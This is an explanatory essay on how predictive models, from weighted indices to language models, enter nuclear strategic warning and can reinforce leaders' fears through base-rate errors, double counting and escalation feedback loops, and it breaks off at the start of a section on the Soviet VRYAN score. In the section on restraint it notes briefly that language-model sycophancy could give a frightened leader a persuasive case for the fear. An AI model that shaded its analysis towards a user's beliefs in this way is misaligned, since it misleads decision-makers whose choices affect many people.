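# Predictive models in strategic warning and the risk that they reinforce leaders' fears

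## What strategic warning is and how a model enters it

Strategic warning is notice, days to months ahead, that an adversary may be preparing to attack. Intelligence services produce it for political leaders and military commanders, who need the time to reinforce a border, disperse a fleet or open negotiations. Between nuclear-armed states, a leader who gets no warning may lose forces that a few days' notice would have saved, while one who gets a false warning may take precautions that look to the other side like preparation for a first strike.

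Predictive models, which turn data about an adversary into a score, a probability or a written forecast, have been part of strategic warning since the Cold War. The KGB ran one called VRYAN in the 1980s, and US agencies now pilot tools based on machine learning. A model might correct its users' fears, for instance by showing how ordinary a worrying event is, or reinforce them by turning the users' own assumptions into a number that looks certain. The effect depends partly on where the model is used between the raw report and the decision, and partly on probability arithmetic that is easy to get wrong.

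### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning comes earlier than tactical warning, ideally while the adversary is still preparing to attack. Tactical warning is notice that an attack is already under way. It usually comes from satellites and radar, minutes before the attack arrives. *Watchman for All Seasons*, an article from the CIA's archive, gives the example of the DEW line, a Cold War chain of radars across the Arctic.

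The boundary between strategic and tactical warning is not fully settled. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) found little consensus within US intelligence on how to define warning. Cynthia Grabo, a US Defense Department warning analyst for 30 years, recorded two competing meanings of "strategic warning" in *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (1972). The official military dictionary defined it as a notification that hostilities "may be imminent", while analysts used it for a judgement that the enemy had probably decided to use force, whenever it might do so. Davis (2003), writing for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, drew the line even earlier. He classed the search for the time and place of a particular strike as tactical and reserved "strategic" for changes in the general level of danger.

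Grabo pointed out that new indications often thin out in the last week or two before an attack, when the large, visible deployments may already be complete. A model that scored only the latest reports would therefore show the danger falling as the attack approached. Defining strategic warning as a judgement of imminence leads people to expect the best warning in the final hours, when the evidence has piled up. *Strategic Warning*, another article from the CIA's archive, describes how strongly this idea influenced American thinking.

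### From a raw report to a leader

Suppose a satellite photographs bombers at a forward airfield where they are not normally parked. The picture arrives among many other reports, which in a crisis can overwhelm the people reading them. *Warning Intelligence* (Grabo, 1987) lists some of these reports: press stories, rumours, disinformation, tips from cranks, and the same fact from several sources that turn out to share one origin. A model can help as early as this stage, by comparing the picture with the airfield's normal appearance and flagging the difference.

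Analysts then compare this picture with a list of indicators, which are observable events, such as troop movements, that they take as signs of preparation for attack. Intelligence services draw up these lists in advance, and the entries are mostly concrete, such as whether the adversary is mobilising, whether units have left their home stations, and whether the state is requisitioning transport for the army. Political indicators are harder to use, because a government planning an attack need not take any particular political step first. A model can keep a running tally of thousands of indicators. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, name this as one of the two most promising uses of AI in the field, along with sketching possible outcomes immediately after a shock.

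Next an analyst has to decide what the bombers' activity means. The bombers may be on exercise, or they may be responding to an alert on the analyst's own side, in which case a move that looks offensive is defensive. Grabo preferred to use a chronology for this, listing each event under the date it happened rather than the date it was reported, so that actions that began together appear together. At this stage a model can estimate a probability or draft the assessment. It can also store background knowledge that analysts may need, and Grabo thought computers could be very useful for this. During the Cuban missile crisis, the officials responsible for US warning learned that some Soviet units were at "combat readiness number one" but could not find out whether that was the highest state of readiness or the lowest. The answer was in Soviet documents, but it was found only after the crisis.

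Finally, the assessment has to reach a leader and convince them. Betts, in *Surprise Attack*, argues that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders disbelieve the warnings rather than because intelligence services fail to give them. But disbelief is not always foolish. Grabo noted that a large mobilisation may deter an adversary who has not yet decided to attack, but could also provoke a pre-emptive strike that would otherwise not have come, and that with nuclear weapons the fear of provoking a war could outweigh the fear of surprise.

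A leader could in principle question a model directly, with no analyst in between. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, worries about a less visible route. He expects AI in ordinary surveillance and intelligence systems to influence nuclear decisions even if no state puts it into nuclear command itself, and he thinks leaders may not know that it has shaped what they see. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend that analysts treat model outputs as data points to compare, not as finished intelligence. That seems right as long as the outputs keep that label, but an output that has been summarized twice can easily be presented as a finding.

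### Three kinds of model

A weighted index is the simplest kind of model. Experts choose the indicators, give each a weight and set a threshold. In an invented example, cancelled leave in missile units scores 2, bombers at forward airfields score 3, a call-up of reserves scores 4, and a total of 8 or more triggers a warning. VRYAN, which scored Soviet power against American power, was similar. Anyone can check the addition, but that won't reveal whether a weight is wrong, because the weights are the experts' opinions.

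A statistical classifier gets its weights from past cases. Its builders label each case by whether violence followed, and the program adjusts the weights until it separates the two groups as well as it can. Given last month's troop levels and clashes in a region, it might return a 12% chance of fighting next month. The ViEWS competition for models of conflict in Africa drew on machine learning of this general sort. Africa has a long record of conflicts to learn from, but no nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states has ever happened. Builders of a classifier for nuclear war therefore have to train it on something else, such as conventional invasions, and hope that the pattern carries over. Balakrishnan and colleagues put scarce and inconsistent data first among the obstacles, followed by the difficulty of modelling what individual leaders will do.

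A language model is trained on a large body of text to produce new text. In another invented example, an analyst pastes in forty reports about the bombers, asks whether the adversary is preparing a first strike, and receives four paragraphs ending in "probability: 30%". The model can use material that is hard to put into a table of numbers, such as a defector's account or the tone of an editorial, and it can give reasons. But the analyst's question already singles out one hypothesis, and the model's reasons, however fluent, may not be the ones that produced the 30%.

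Grabo devoted a chapter of her 1972 handbook to whether computers could help with warning, and her main objection applies to all three kinds. She argued that choosing the inputs would probably be the most critical decision, and that the person making it, who would normally not be a senior expert, could end up with more influence over the outcome than the policy maker. She also thought computers were unsuited to problems that are not numerical and rarely repeat. The first part of that objection is weaker now that language models handle prose well, but the events are still rare.

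### Errors, biases and the price of sensitivity

A forecaster can raise a false alarm, by warning of an attack that isn't coming, or miss an attack by failing to warn of it. How many of each error to expect depends on the base rate, which is how often attacks happen overall. When the base rate is very low, simple accuracy is a poor measure of a forecaster. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Richard Betts (1978) repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year the worriers predicted war, every year he denied it, and he "was only wrong twice". At one forecast a year, he was about 96% accurate, but he missed both world wars.

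Calibration is a better test for anyone who states probabilities. It measures how closely those probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated model gives an event a 10% probability on a hundred occasions, the event should follow on about ten of them. Verbal warnings are hard to check this way because readers attach quite different odds to words such as "probable". Numerical probabilities can be checked, but only with enough cases, and there are none for nuclear attack.

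It can even be unclear whether a warning was a hit or an error. An attacker who learns that the victim is alert may call off the attack, so that a successful warning is recorded as a false alarm. Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* for a spectrum of outcomes between success and failure, partly because warning processes are too complex to grade as simply pass or fail.

Betts explains that making a warning system more sensitive reduces the risk of surprise but causes more false alarms. People who have sat through many false alarms pay less attention to the next one, so some of the gain disappears. In May 1973 the Israeli command thought an Arab attack more likely than it did that October. When no attack came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility, and he could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right.

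*False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on public hazard warnings, reports that false alarms usually do not reduce the public's response to later warnings if people learn the reasons for them. I expect this finding to be less reassuring for strategic warning, where perhaps only the adversary's leaders know why the attack did not come.

Two biases make people less likely to discount alarms, and a fearful leader using a model that reports high confidence is exposed to both. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and credit evidence for what one already believes. Grabo observed that people may need a large amount of unambiguous evidence before they even consider a contrary hypothesis. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Shanahan expects it to be worst in a crisis, when time is short, facts are ambiguous and stress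 is extreme.

### What one alarm is worth

Bayes' rule updates the initial probability of an event using new evidence. Grabo recommended the method to warning analysts because it forces them to weigh each piece of evidence separately, including evidence they would like to ignore. It also forces them to state the initial probability they assumed.

Take a model with invented numbers. It issues a verdict every day, catches 95% of real preparations for attack, and raises a false alarm on 1% of quiet days. If p is the probability of a real preparation before the verdict, then after an alarm it is:

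(0.95 × p) / (0.95 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p))

Suppose there is one real preparation in 50 years and, for simplicity, that it lasts one day. Fifty years contain about 18,260 days, so a 1% false alarm rate produces about 183 false alarms. The model catches 95% of real preparations, so it will probably also give one true alarm. Any particular alarm is therefore right about 0.5% of the time. Most alarms are false because days without preparations are far more common than days with them.

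If a user who already puts the chance of attack at 10% receives the same alarm, the formula gives about 91%. In both cases the alarm multiplies the odds of attack by 95 (0.95 divided by 0.01), so odds of 1 to 9 become 95 to 9, while odds of 1 to 18,260 become roughly 1 to 190. What an alarm means therefore depends heavily on how likely the user already thought an attack was.

Changing the threshold shows Betts's trade-off in the same terms. The figures for the other two settings are also invented.

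| Setting | Real preparations caught | False alarms on quiet days | False alarms in 50 years | Alarm is right, starting from the base rate | Alarm is right, starting from 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive | 99% | 5% | 913 | 0.1% | 69% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 183 | 0.5% | 91% |
| Strict | 60% | 0.1% | 18 | 3% | 99% |

The strict setting avoids most of the false alarms but has a 40% chance of missing a real attack. Someone who starts from the base rate would still expect about 97% of its alarms to be false.

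Such a user may still have reason to act on the warning. Grabo thought that even an estimated 10% chance of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have been enough to get the fleet dispersed. A chance of 1 in 190 is smaller, but it is 95 times what it was the day before. That could easily justify another satellite pass, though it would be a bad reason to put bombers in the air.

The user who starts at 10% is not necessarily wrong either. In the middle of a real confrontation, the average over fifty mostly quiet years is a poor starting point, and 10% might be a sober reading of good evidence. It might also be a preconception, and the formula gives the same result in both cases. Grabo warned that senior officials usually see less of the detailed evidence than working analysts do, and so are likely to rely more on what they already believe.

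Bayes' rule also applies when a model raises no alarm. If the middle model raises none, the fear of the user who started at 10% should fall sharply, to about 0.6%. But a user who accepts the 91% after an alarm and ignores the days without one is no longer following Bayes' rule, and their estimate can only go up. If each day's error is independent, a user watching a peaceful adversary has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one false alarm in a month.

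## Theory: how a forecast can strengthen the fear it is meant to test

Bayes' rule treats an alarm as a measurement of a world that stays the same afterwards, but in a confrontation the world rarely does. A leader who receives an alarm may order closer surveillance, grow more afraid or put forces on alert, and any of these can change the data behind the next alarm. This creates a feedback loop, which can run through intelligence collection, belief or action.

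Governments can get into any of these loops without a predictive model. A model changes how strongly each round of a loop affects the next, and in principle it could weaken the loop as well as strengthen it.

### Collection: closer watching finds more to worry about

In the simplest feedback loop, a warning changes what intelligence officers report. After a warning, leaders ask for a closer watch on signs of attack. Headquarters passes the request to officers in the field, who then know what their superiors want to hear about. These officers risk very little by reporting a harmless oddity, but may lose their careers if they leave out something that later proves important. The number of alarming reports grows, the next assessment is gloomier, and the leadership asks for more reports. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, described a "vicious circle" of this sort in the Soviet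 RYaN programme.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be even if the adversary does nothing new. Suppose 100 officers each file one report a week and 2% of the reports are alarming, so headquarters receives two alarming reports a week. After a scare, headquarters asks for twice as many reports and tells officers to include doubtful cases, which raises the alarming share to 6%. It now receives 12 alarming reports a week. A model that counts alarming reports will show a sixfold rise in danger. A model that divides that count by the total number of reports will still show a threefold rise, because the officers' standard for "alarming" has changed and the data don't include that change.

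People who read the reports by hand have the same problem. Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian of Pearl Harbor, observed that expectations determine which signals get attention. A model may help if its data come from a source that collects the same information however worried leaders are. For example, a satellite that photographs every airfield every day gives counts that analysts can compare from month to month. If frightened leaders redirect the satellite, their fears again influence which data the model receives.

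### Belief: counting the same evidence twice

A second loop can run even if nobody collects anything new. Suppose the base rate is 0.1%, or one comparable situation in a thousand. Worrying evidence then arrives with a likelihood ratio of 250, which means that it is 250 times as likely to appear if the adversary is preparing an attack as if it is not. These numbers are invented too. In odds:

- before the evidence: 1 to 999, or 0.1%
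- after the evidence: 250 to 999, or about 20%

The analysts report 20%. The leader also consults a model. It uses the same base rate and reports as the analysts, so it also returns 20%, and the leader learns only that the analysts calculated correctly.

The leader may treat the model's forecast as independent evidence, even though it is based on the same reports that raised the leader's own estimate from 0.1% to 20%. That increase takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 250. If the model's evidence were independent, the leader should multiply the odds by 250 again, which gives 62,500 to 999, or about 98%. Because the reports are the same, the estimate should stay at 20%. If an ally's model also used those reports, the same mistake would take the leader above 99.99%.

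Few leaders multiply odds in their heads, but hearing that "two separate assessments agree" can have much the same effect. The mistake is counting the same evidence twice, and it is easy to make because a model's output has a number attached and comes from a different office than the reports that went into it. Grabo's complaint that several sources often share one origin applies here.

To avoid the mistake, the leader must ask how much more likely the model's output would be before an attack than in peacetime, given everything the analysts have already seen. If the model only reprocesses their reports, its output would be 20% in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the leader's estimate should not change. If the model also uses data on rail traffic that the analysts missed, the ratio might be 2, and the estimate should rise to 33%. Only separate evidence as strong as the first would justify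 98%.

Assumptions can distort a forecast as much as counting evidence twice. Suppose the leadership already puts the chance of attack at 10%, and the model's builders, who work for that leadership, enter 10% as the base rate. The same evidence, counted only once, now produces 97% because the model's finding includes the leadership's own guess.

The same arithmetic shows how a model could correct a fear. A leader who instinctively puts the probability at 80%, then learns that the evidence and a defensible base rate support only 20%, has reason to ask where the other 60 points came from. This works only if the leader sees the base rate and is willing to argue about it.

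Events may not show whether a leader's fear of attack was justified. Jervis (1988) points out in *War and Misperception* that a single outcome can hardly refute a probabilistic judgement, and that a state's intentions may be impossible to establish even when historians can read all its records. A leader who put the chance of an attack at 98% and then sees none can conclude that the alert deterred it.

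### Action: one side's precaution is the other side's indicator

The third loop involves the adversary. Because of a model's score, a leader disperses bombers so that a surprise attack cannot catch them all on the ground. The adversary's satellites photograph the dispersal. Bomber dispersal is on its analysts' own list of indicators, so its leaders move missile launchers out of garrison. That movement is an indicator in the first side's model, so the score rises. The leader takes the rise as confirmation of the first warning and raises the alert again.

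Here, unlike in the belief loop, the danger itself may have grown, because both sides now have forces at high readiness and less time to correct a mistake. If the model's score then rises, the higher score may be accurate, even though the earlier score helped create the danger.

The American economist Thomas Schelling wrote the classic analysis of this problem, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). He asked whether a small initial chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" as each side came to fear the other's fear. The paper, reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980), begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot ("he thinks we shall; so he will;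 so we must").

Schelling first found that this chain of reasoning does not work for perfectly rational players who know each other's situation. He gave each side a payoff of 1 if nobody attacks, 0 if both attack at once, 0.5 for attacking by surprise and −0.5 for suffering a surprise attack. Peace is therefore best for both. He then gave each side a known chance of attacking anyway, through irrationality or accident. If that chance is 20% on both sides, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both hold back. If it is 80%, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The switch comes abruptly at 50%. Below that level, worrying about the other side's worries adds nothing to the basic danger, and above it war is certain.

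He did find the multiplier once he relaxed the assumptions. Nervousness is enough to produce it. If fear makes the householder's trigger finger less steady, and the burglar can see that, each one's fear raises the other's. A government that decides by vote could behave the same way, because a greater danger would persuade more of its members to vote for an attack. But an imperfect warning system is the case that matters most for predictive models.

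Schelling imagined a warning system that can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. On a fixed budget, fewer misses mean more false alarms, the trade-off Betts described. A side that comes to think an attack is more likely will sensibly accept more false alarms to miss fewer attacks. In Schelling's model, however, a false alarm can set off a mistaken "retaliation", so this adjustment makes that side more dangerous to its rival, which then has reason to adjust its own system. The process settles only if the reactions are weak enough. When each side's chance of launching a mistaken attack rises by some fraction of any rise in the other's, the product of the two fractions must be less than 1.

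Even when this process settles, both sides are worse off than they would be with less sensitive systems. Schelling showed that if the two sides are equally likely to attack deliberately and must have identical systems, their best bargain would be to have no warning systems at all. This holds only if both prefer peace to winning by surprise. He also warned that some technical improvements could lead both sides to accept more false alarms than before. But he found that making the rival much harder to surprise can be stabilising, because attacking it by mistake would then do the first side more harm, giving that side a reason to be more careful.

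Schelling's seagull example concerns tactical warning. A false alarm from a strategic warning model would normally lead a government to disperse forces and call up reservists, with people deciding at every step. That gives them more chances to stop, but it also makes their interpretation of the other side's moves more important.

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis set out a spiral model in which two states could live with each other but overestimate each other's hostility. Each relies on threats and arms to stay safe, and each takes the other's reply as proof of aggression. A handout on MIT OpenCourseWare compares this with the model behind deterrence theory, which also explains war by misperception, but of the opposite kind. In the deterrence model, an aggressor underestimates how willing its opponents are to fight, and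 conciliation encourages the aggressor.

Jervis notes that overestimates and underestimates of hostility have both led to war. He uses the 1930s to show how hard it is to judge hostility correctly, since the appeasers misread Hitler completely and their critics failed to see that only a war could stop him. A warning model designed to calm its users would therefore help in a spiral but could be disastrous against a real aggressor. Its designers would have to know in advance which situation they were in, which is what the model is supposed to help determine.

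Jervis also observed that when an adversary does something unexpected and unwelcome, leaders usually conclude that they misread its motives, and seldom that they misread the situation it faced. In the action loop above, that situation includes the bombers the first side has just dispersed. If the first side's model records the missile launchers but not the dispersal, the omission builds the same mistake into its forecasts.

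Nuclear weapons change the stakes but may not change the psychology. Jervis found it hard to see how errors like those before earlier wars could have the same effect when leaders know how destructive a nuclear war would be. He thought such errors could still lead to war in two ways. Leaders might believe that a dangerous policy was safe, or, late in a deep conflict, they might come to believe that war was inevitable and that striking first was the only way to limit the destruction. A forecast of 98% could plausibly contribute to the second belief.

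A better model could not prevent every spiral either. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish spirals caused by misperception from those caused by security competition. In the second kind, two states may understand each other quite well and still be unable to protect themselves without endangering each other.

### How strong does the reaction have to be?

A simple formula shows why the strength of the reaction matters so much. Let p be one side's estimate of the chance of attack:

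p(next) = a + b × p(now)

Here a is the estimate that would remain if nobody reacted, and b is the share of today's fear that comes back through the adversary's response. If b is between 0 and 1, the estimate settles at a/(1 − b). Schelling's multiplier has the same form, with the product of the two sides' reactions in place of b. The table uses a = 0.1 and invented values of b.

| Reaction (b) | Start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | Settles at |
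| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

With b = 0.5, the loop doubles the original fear and then stops, while with b = 0.85 it multiplies the fear by almost seven. At b = 0.9 the estimate rises slowly towards certainty, and above that the formula gives results greater than 1, which can't be probabilities. After one round, the two cases in the table differ by less than four percentage points, and leaders in a real crisis would have no reliable way to measure b.

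A model affects b through the way it interprets the adversary's moves. Suppose analysts set it to give half weight to any adversary movement that follows an alert on their own side. If that halved b from 0.85 to 0.425, the estimate would settle at 0.17 instead of 0.67. But if the adversary really was preparing to attack, the model would also give half weight to the evidence of those preparations when it mattered.

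The reaction can also be negative. If a leader responds to a rising estimate by telephoning the adversary or calling off an exercise, the adversary may stand some forces down. With b = −0.5, the estimate settles at about 0.07, lower than if nobody had reacted. Whether the loop makes warning dangerous therefore depends on what people do when they are warned.

The formula is only an illustration. It assumes that each reaction is proportional to the fear behind it and that b never changes, but real leaders may ignore several warnings and then respond suddenly to one.

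### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Computer scientists have studied this problem outside war. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative when they influence the outcome they aim to predict. In their example, a bank charges an applicant a high interest rate because it thinks the applicant is likely to default, and the high rate makes default more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, holds that this happens whenever a model makes predictions about people.

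Standard machine learning assumes a model learns from a fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues instead write the distribution as D(θ), where θ is the model's parameters, because the data depend on which model people are acting on. Engineers usually handle shifting data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect the resulting data, fit a new model to them and deploy that one. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped to produce would give the same model.

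They prove that retraining converges to a single stable model, given a suitably smooth and curved loss function (the formula that penalises errors), if

ε < γ/β

The term ε measures how sensitive the world is to the model, as the most the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss function can change, and γ is the function's minimum curvature, which ensures that each retraining has a single best answer. If ε is at least γ/β, retraining can fail to converge.

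The alert formula is a simple case of this. Suppose a model forecasts an attack with probability p, and an attack then follows with probability a + b × p. Retraining the model to minimise its squared error makes a + b × p the next forecast. For this loss, β and γ are equal and ε is the absolute value of b, so when b is positive the condition is that b is less than 1.

A stable forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still be harmful. At b = 0.85, the stable forecast is 67%, and an attack would follow 67% of the time. Choosing the forecast with the lowest error would be even worse. With the same numbers, a forecast of 100% would lead to an attack 95% of the time, for an average squared error of 0.05, compared with 0.22 for the stable forecast and 0.10 for a forecast of zero. Ordinary retraining would not arrive at the 100% forecast, but developers who searched directly for the most accurate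 model might, because in this hypothetical example the forecast that makes war most likely also has the lowest error.

Sometimes no forecast is stable. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example that is easy to apply to warning. A leader reinforces the border whenever the forecast probability of attack is 50% or higher, and this always deters the attack. Below 50%, the leader does nothing and the attack always comes. A forecast of 100% therefore prevents the attack, so retraining produces a forecast of 0%. That lets the attack happen, so retraining produces 100% again, and the forecasts alternate forever.

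Successful deterrence creates a related problem for anyone who retrains a warning model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* notes that doctors often predict an illness to prevent it, and that acting on predictions can degrade a model's performance. If warnings deter attacks, the record will contain many indicators that no attack followed. A model retrained on that record would rate those indicators as harmless, which would weaken leaders' fear, possibly just before the fear is justified.

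Several parts of the theory do not carry over to nuclear crises:

- It assumes a fixed response, so that deploying the same model at two different times has the same effect. An adversary learns, and leaders who have sat through a false alarm may react differently to the next one.
- The convergence result requires a small change in the model to have only a small effect on the data. Alert levels move in steps, as in the border example.
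- The basic version has one model and one population. In a confrontation both sides may be running models and revising them.
- Retraining needs outcomes. A bank sees thousands of loans repaid or not, while a model of nuclear war has no past cases, and after the first one there might be nobody left to retrain it.

Later work has loosened some of these assumptions. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes two extensions. In one, users lose trust in a model when its predictions are inaccurate, and in the other, several players retrain at the same time. Each extension has its own conditions for convergence, and nobody has shown that a nuclear crisis meets them.

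*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) separates the general case, in which a model can change both the evidence it uses and the outcome, from a narrower one in which it can change only the outcome. A crisis belongs to the general case because an adversary that learns which indicators the other side watches can hide its bombers while keeping its plans the same. It can also change its plans without moving the bombers.

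Language models can add another feedback loop if their drafts end up in the files that later models learn from. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* reports that retraining on a model's own output still converges if generated data make up a small enough share of the total. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* notes that models can lose part of the original range of the data when the share is too large. In strategic warning, models would be most likely to lose the rare cases.

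### Johnson's argument about generative AI

James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, argued in 2026 that generative AI could make a nuclear crisis less stable. He starts by distinguishing forecasting, which estimates how likely an event is, from foresight, which imagines many possible futures so that people are less surprised by whichever one arrives. No one is supposed to believe any one of these futures in particular. But a generative system can produce a polished combination of a probability, a narrative and an animated map, and a leader under pressure may mistake an imagined future for an estimate. Johnson calls the result "synthetic foresight".

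He describes three ways it could do harm. First, it could normalise worst cases. Intelligence officials have been reluctant to predict catastrophes, because such predictions are usually wrong and damage the reputation of whoever makes them. That concern does not constrain a model. If it keeps simulating a Chinese nuclear response to American naval activity near Taiwan, planners may start to treat that response as normal, however implausible it is by historical standards. The training data could add to the problem, because scholars have written much more about how crises escalate than about crises that subsided.

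The second is that it misreads intent. In Johnson's example, Iran calibrated its 2025 retaliation against an American base in Qatar to avoid casualties. Human analysts read this as a sign of restraint, but a model might have classified the attack simply as aggression.

The third is a synthetic feedback loop, which joins the belief loop to the action loop. One side takes its simulations as proof that an attack is coming and changes its posture. The other side, perhaps using a model of its own, takes the change as confirmation of hostile intent and responds in kind.

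Johnson illustrates the argument with two fictional scenarios. In the first, set in the Taiwan Strait in 2028, an American system called Starfire gives an 82% probability of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours. Officers suggest that China may only be making a show of force, but the admiral fears another Pearl Harbor. American forces raise their alert and disperse aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. A Chinese system then puts the chance of an American strike at 91%, China mobilises its missile brigades, and Starfire's estimate rises to 95%.

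The second scenario is set in South Asia in 2029, after a bombing in Kashmir. An Indian system estimates a 74% chance that Pakistan is preparing nuclear signalling, partly because of night-time fuel convoys. An analyst objects that the convoys fit Pakistan's annual exercise. India quietly disperses some forces anyway, a Pakistani system estimates an 81% chance that India has adopted a pre-emptive posture, and Pakistan's response raises the Indian system's estimate.

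In the Taiwan story, Starfire's estimate rises from 82% to 95% after China mobilises, which multiplies the odds by about four. By Bayes' rule, that increase is justified only if China was about four times as likely to mobilise if it was planning to strike as if it was not. But American forces had just gone on alert, and China might well have mobilised out of fear even if it had no plan to strike. If it would have mobilised in either case, the mobilisation is no evidence of China's original plan, and the estimate should have stayed at 82%. The new alerts might still have made war more likely, but that is a different claim and calls for a different response.

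The first 82% is just as questionable. The analyst in the story says the system has never given a probability that high before. If so, nobody can know how often such a forecast comes true.

Johnson supports his theory with argument and these two fictional scenarios, which he developed with the help of language models including ChatGPT. The argument draws on real research into bias, intelligence failure and simulated crises, so it is more than speculation. He wrote the scenarios to illustrate his mechanisms. They show that the mechanisms fit together into a believable sequence of events, but not how often that sequence would occur. It requires all four of these steps, each of them plausible: leaders must treat generated scenarios as forecasts, the model must count reactions to its own side's moves as new evidence, the adversary must answer alerts with alerts, and dissenting analysts on both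 sides must lose the argument.

He does not claim that this outcome is inevitable, and he accepts that AI could support restraint if institutions use it well. The technology seems to have weakened the loop during a recent crisis between India and Pakistan. He notes reports that analytic tools helped clarify activity at Pakistani bases, making it less likely that routine movements would be mistaken for nuclear preparations.

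RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes a more useful role for the kind of system that worries Johnson. It expects many specialised models, which would separately map the possible steps of an escalation, the adversary's perceptions and the ways a conflict might end. A leader who sees several pathways is less likely to fix on one, but this depends on the models being different enough to produce different results. If they share training data and assumptions, treating their agreement as independent confirmation would be double counting on a larger scale.

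### The case for restraint

Marcus Holmes of William & Mary and Nicholas Wheeler of the University of Birmingham, who also wrote a policy brief in ANU's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025), are more hopeful about the technology. They argue that AI's "detached and unemotional analysis" can help leaders understand an adversary and see more room for restraint. According to Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, a press summary of their paper, they think AI could help decipher an adversary's multiple motives in a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. They want AI to complement human judgement and remain under human oversight.

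The empathy they have in mind is the leader's, with the model as an aid. Scimex reports them saying that the machine cannot feel fear or trust. It could still list the reasons why fear might have led to an adversary's latest action.

This could greatly change the numbers in the belief loop. A likelihood ratio of 250 might mean that the worrying evidence is certain to appear before an attack and has a 0.4% chance of appearing otherwise. Suppose the model shows that the adversary holds an exercise at this time of year, or is responding to an alert, and that the evidence therefore has a 5% chance of appearing without any plan to attack. The ratio then drops from 250 to 20, and the probability of attack drops from 20% to 2%.

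Holmes and Wheeler's case requires the innocent explanation to be true, or at least to be given no more weight than it deserves, since an adversary could use an exercise as cover. It also requires a model that offers the explanation to a leader who isn't looking for one. Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to shift their answers towards what the user seems to believe, would make that less likely, and a frightened leader could end up with a well-written account of why the fear is justified. The leader must also still be willing to listen, and a calm tone alone cannot guarantee that.

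Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, examines whether states would let AI become dangerous. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he suggests that awareness of the risks could make leaders more cautious about when to rely on algorithms and when to rely on people. This claim is about caution in using AI and does not imply that leaders would be more cautious in a crisis generally. His largely practical reasons are that militaries want their systems to work and test them heavily, and that leaders do not like to give up control over nuclear escalation. He also thinks many pessimistic arguments assume that states will act against these obvious interests.

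Horowitz expects trust in a new technology to pass through three stages. At first, users expect more than the technology can deliver, and automation bias is the main danger. After disappointments, they may trust it less than it deserves. With experience, their expectations come to match its performance. Distrust is also a risk, because people may ignore a good system's evidence that an alarm is false. But Horowitz allows that slightly too much distrust could be useful in detecting missile attacks, as a hedge against automation bias.

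His central prediction is that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability (its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack), the less reason it has to take risks with AI. He suggests that states that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted to automate. This fits the loops, because the most fearful states would also be the most likely to adopt a risky system, so caution would be weakest where a false alarm could do the most harm.

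Much of Horowitz's argument concerns tactical warning and control over weapons, and it is less reassuring about strategic warning. The American commitment he cites, to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use, does not cover the ordinary intelligence systems that worry Shanahan. Militaries would have to be cautious about those systems too, although they look far less dangerous than launch systems. His third stage also requires analysts to learn from experience how well a model forecasts, which they can do for conventional fighting but much less for nuclear crises, because those are rare.

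Another hopeful argument, made by Horowitz, is that faster detection could give leaders longer to think. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) similarly argues that AI could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it extends decision time. This is easy to accept for tactical warning, where leaders have minutes. The effect of an extra week of strategic warning is less clear, because the two sides could use it to talk or to go through several more rounds of alert and counter-alert. With b = 0.85, the estimate in the table rises from 0.10 to 0.42 in five rounds.

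Horowitz says that the evidence to settle the question does not yet exist. His essay belongs to a roundtable that opens with *Introduction*. *Introduction* grants that AI could help leaders separate signals from noise and reduce misperception, but describes the contributors as collectively pessimistic in the short to medium term. One reason it gives is that so few nuclear crises have occurred that developers may have to train systems on simulations and wargames. A model trained that way would learn from people's ideas about how crises unfold, including their fears.

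## The Soviet VRYAN model: what it measured and how

In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, used two similarly named methods to try to foresee an American surprise attack. VRYAN was a computer model that scored Soviet power against American power. RYaN was a programme in which intelligence officers abroad looked for signs of preparation, such as government staff working late. RYaN is short for the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", and the V in VRYAN adds "surprise".

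Officials at the time mixed up the names VRYAN and RYaN. Bulgarian intelligence officers monitored "VRYAN indicators", and a 1988 American intelligence estimate used VRYAN for both the model and the RYaN collection programme. The distinction matters because the model's score showed whether the Soviet Union had become weak enough to tempt an attacker, while RYaN's officers looked for evidence that an attacker was getting ready.

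### The score

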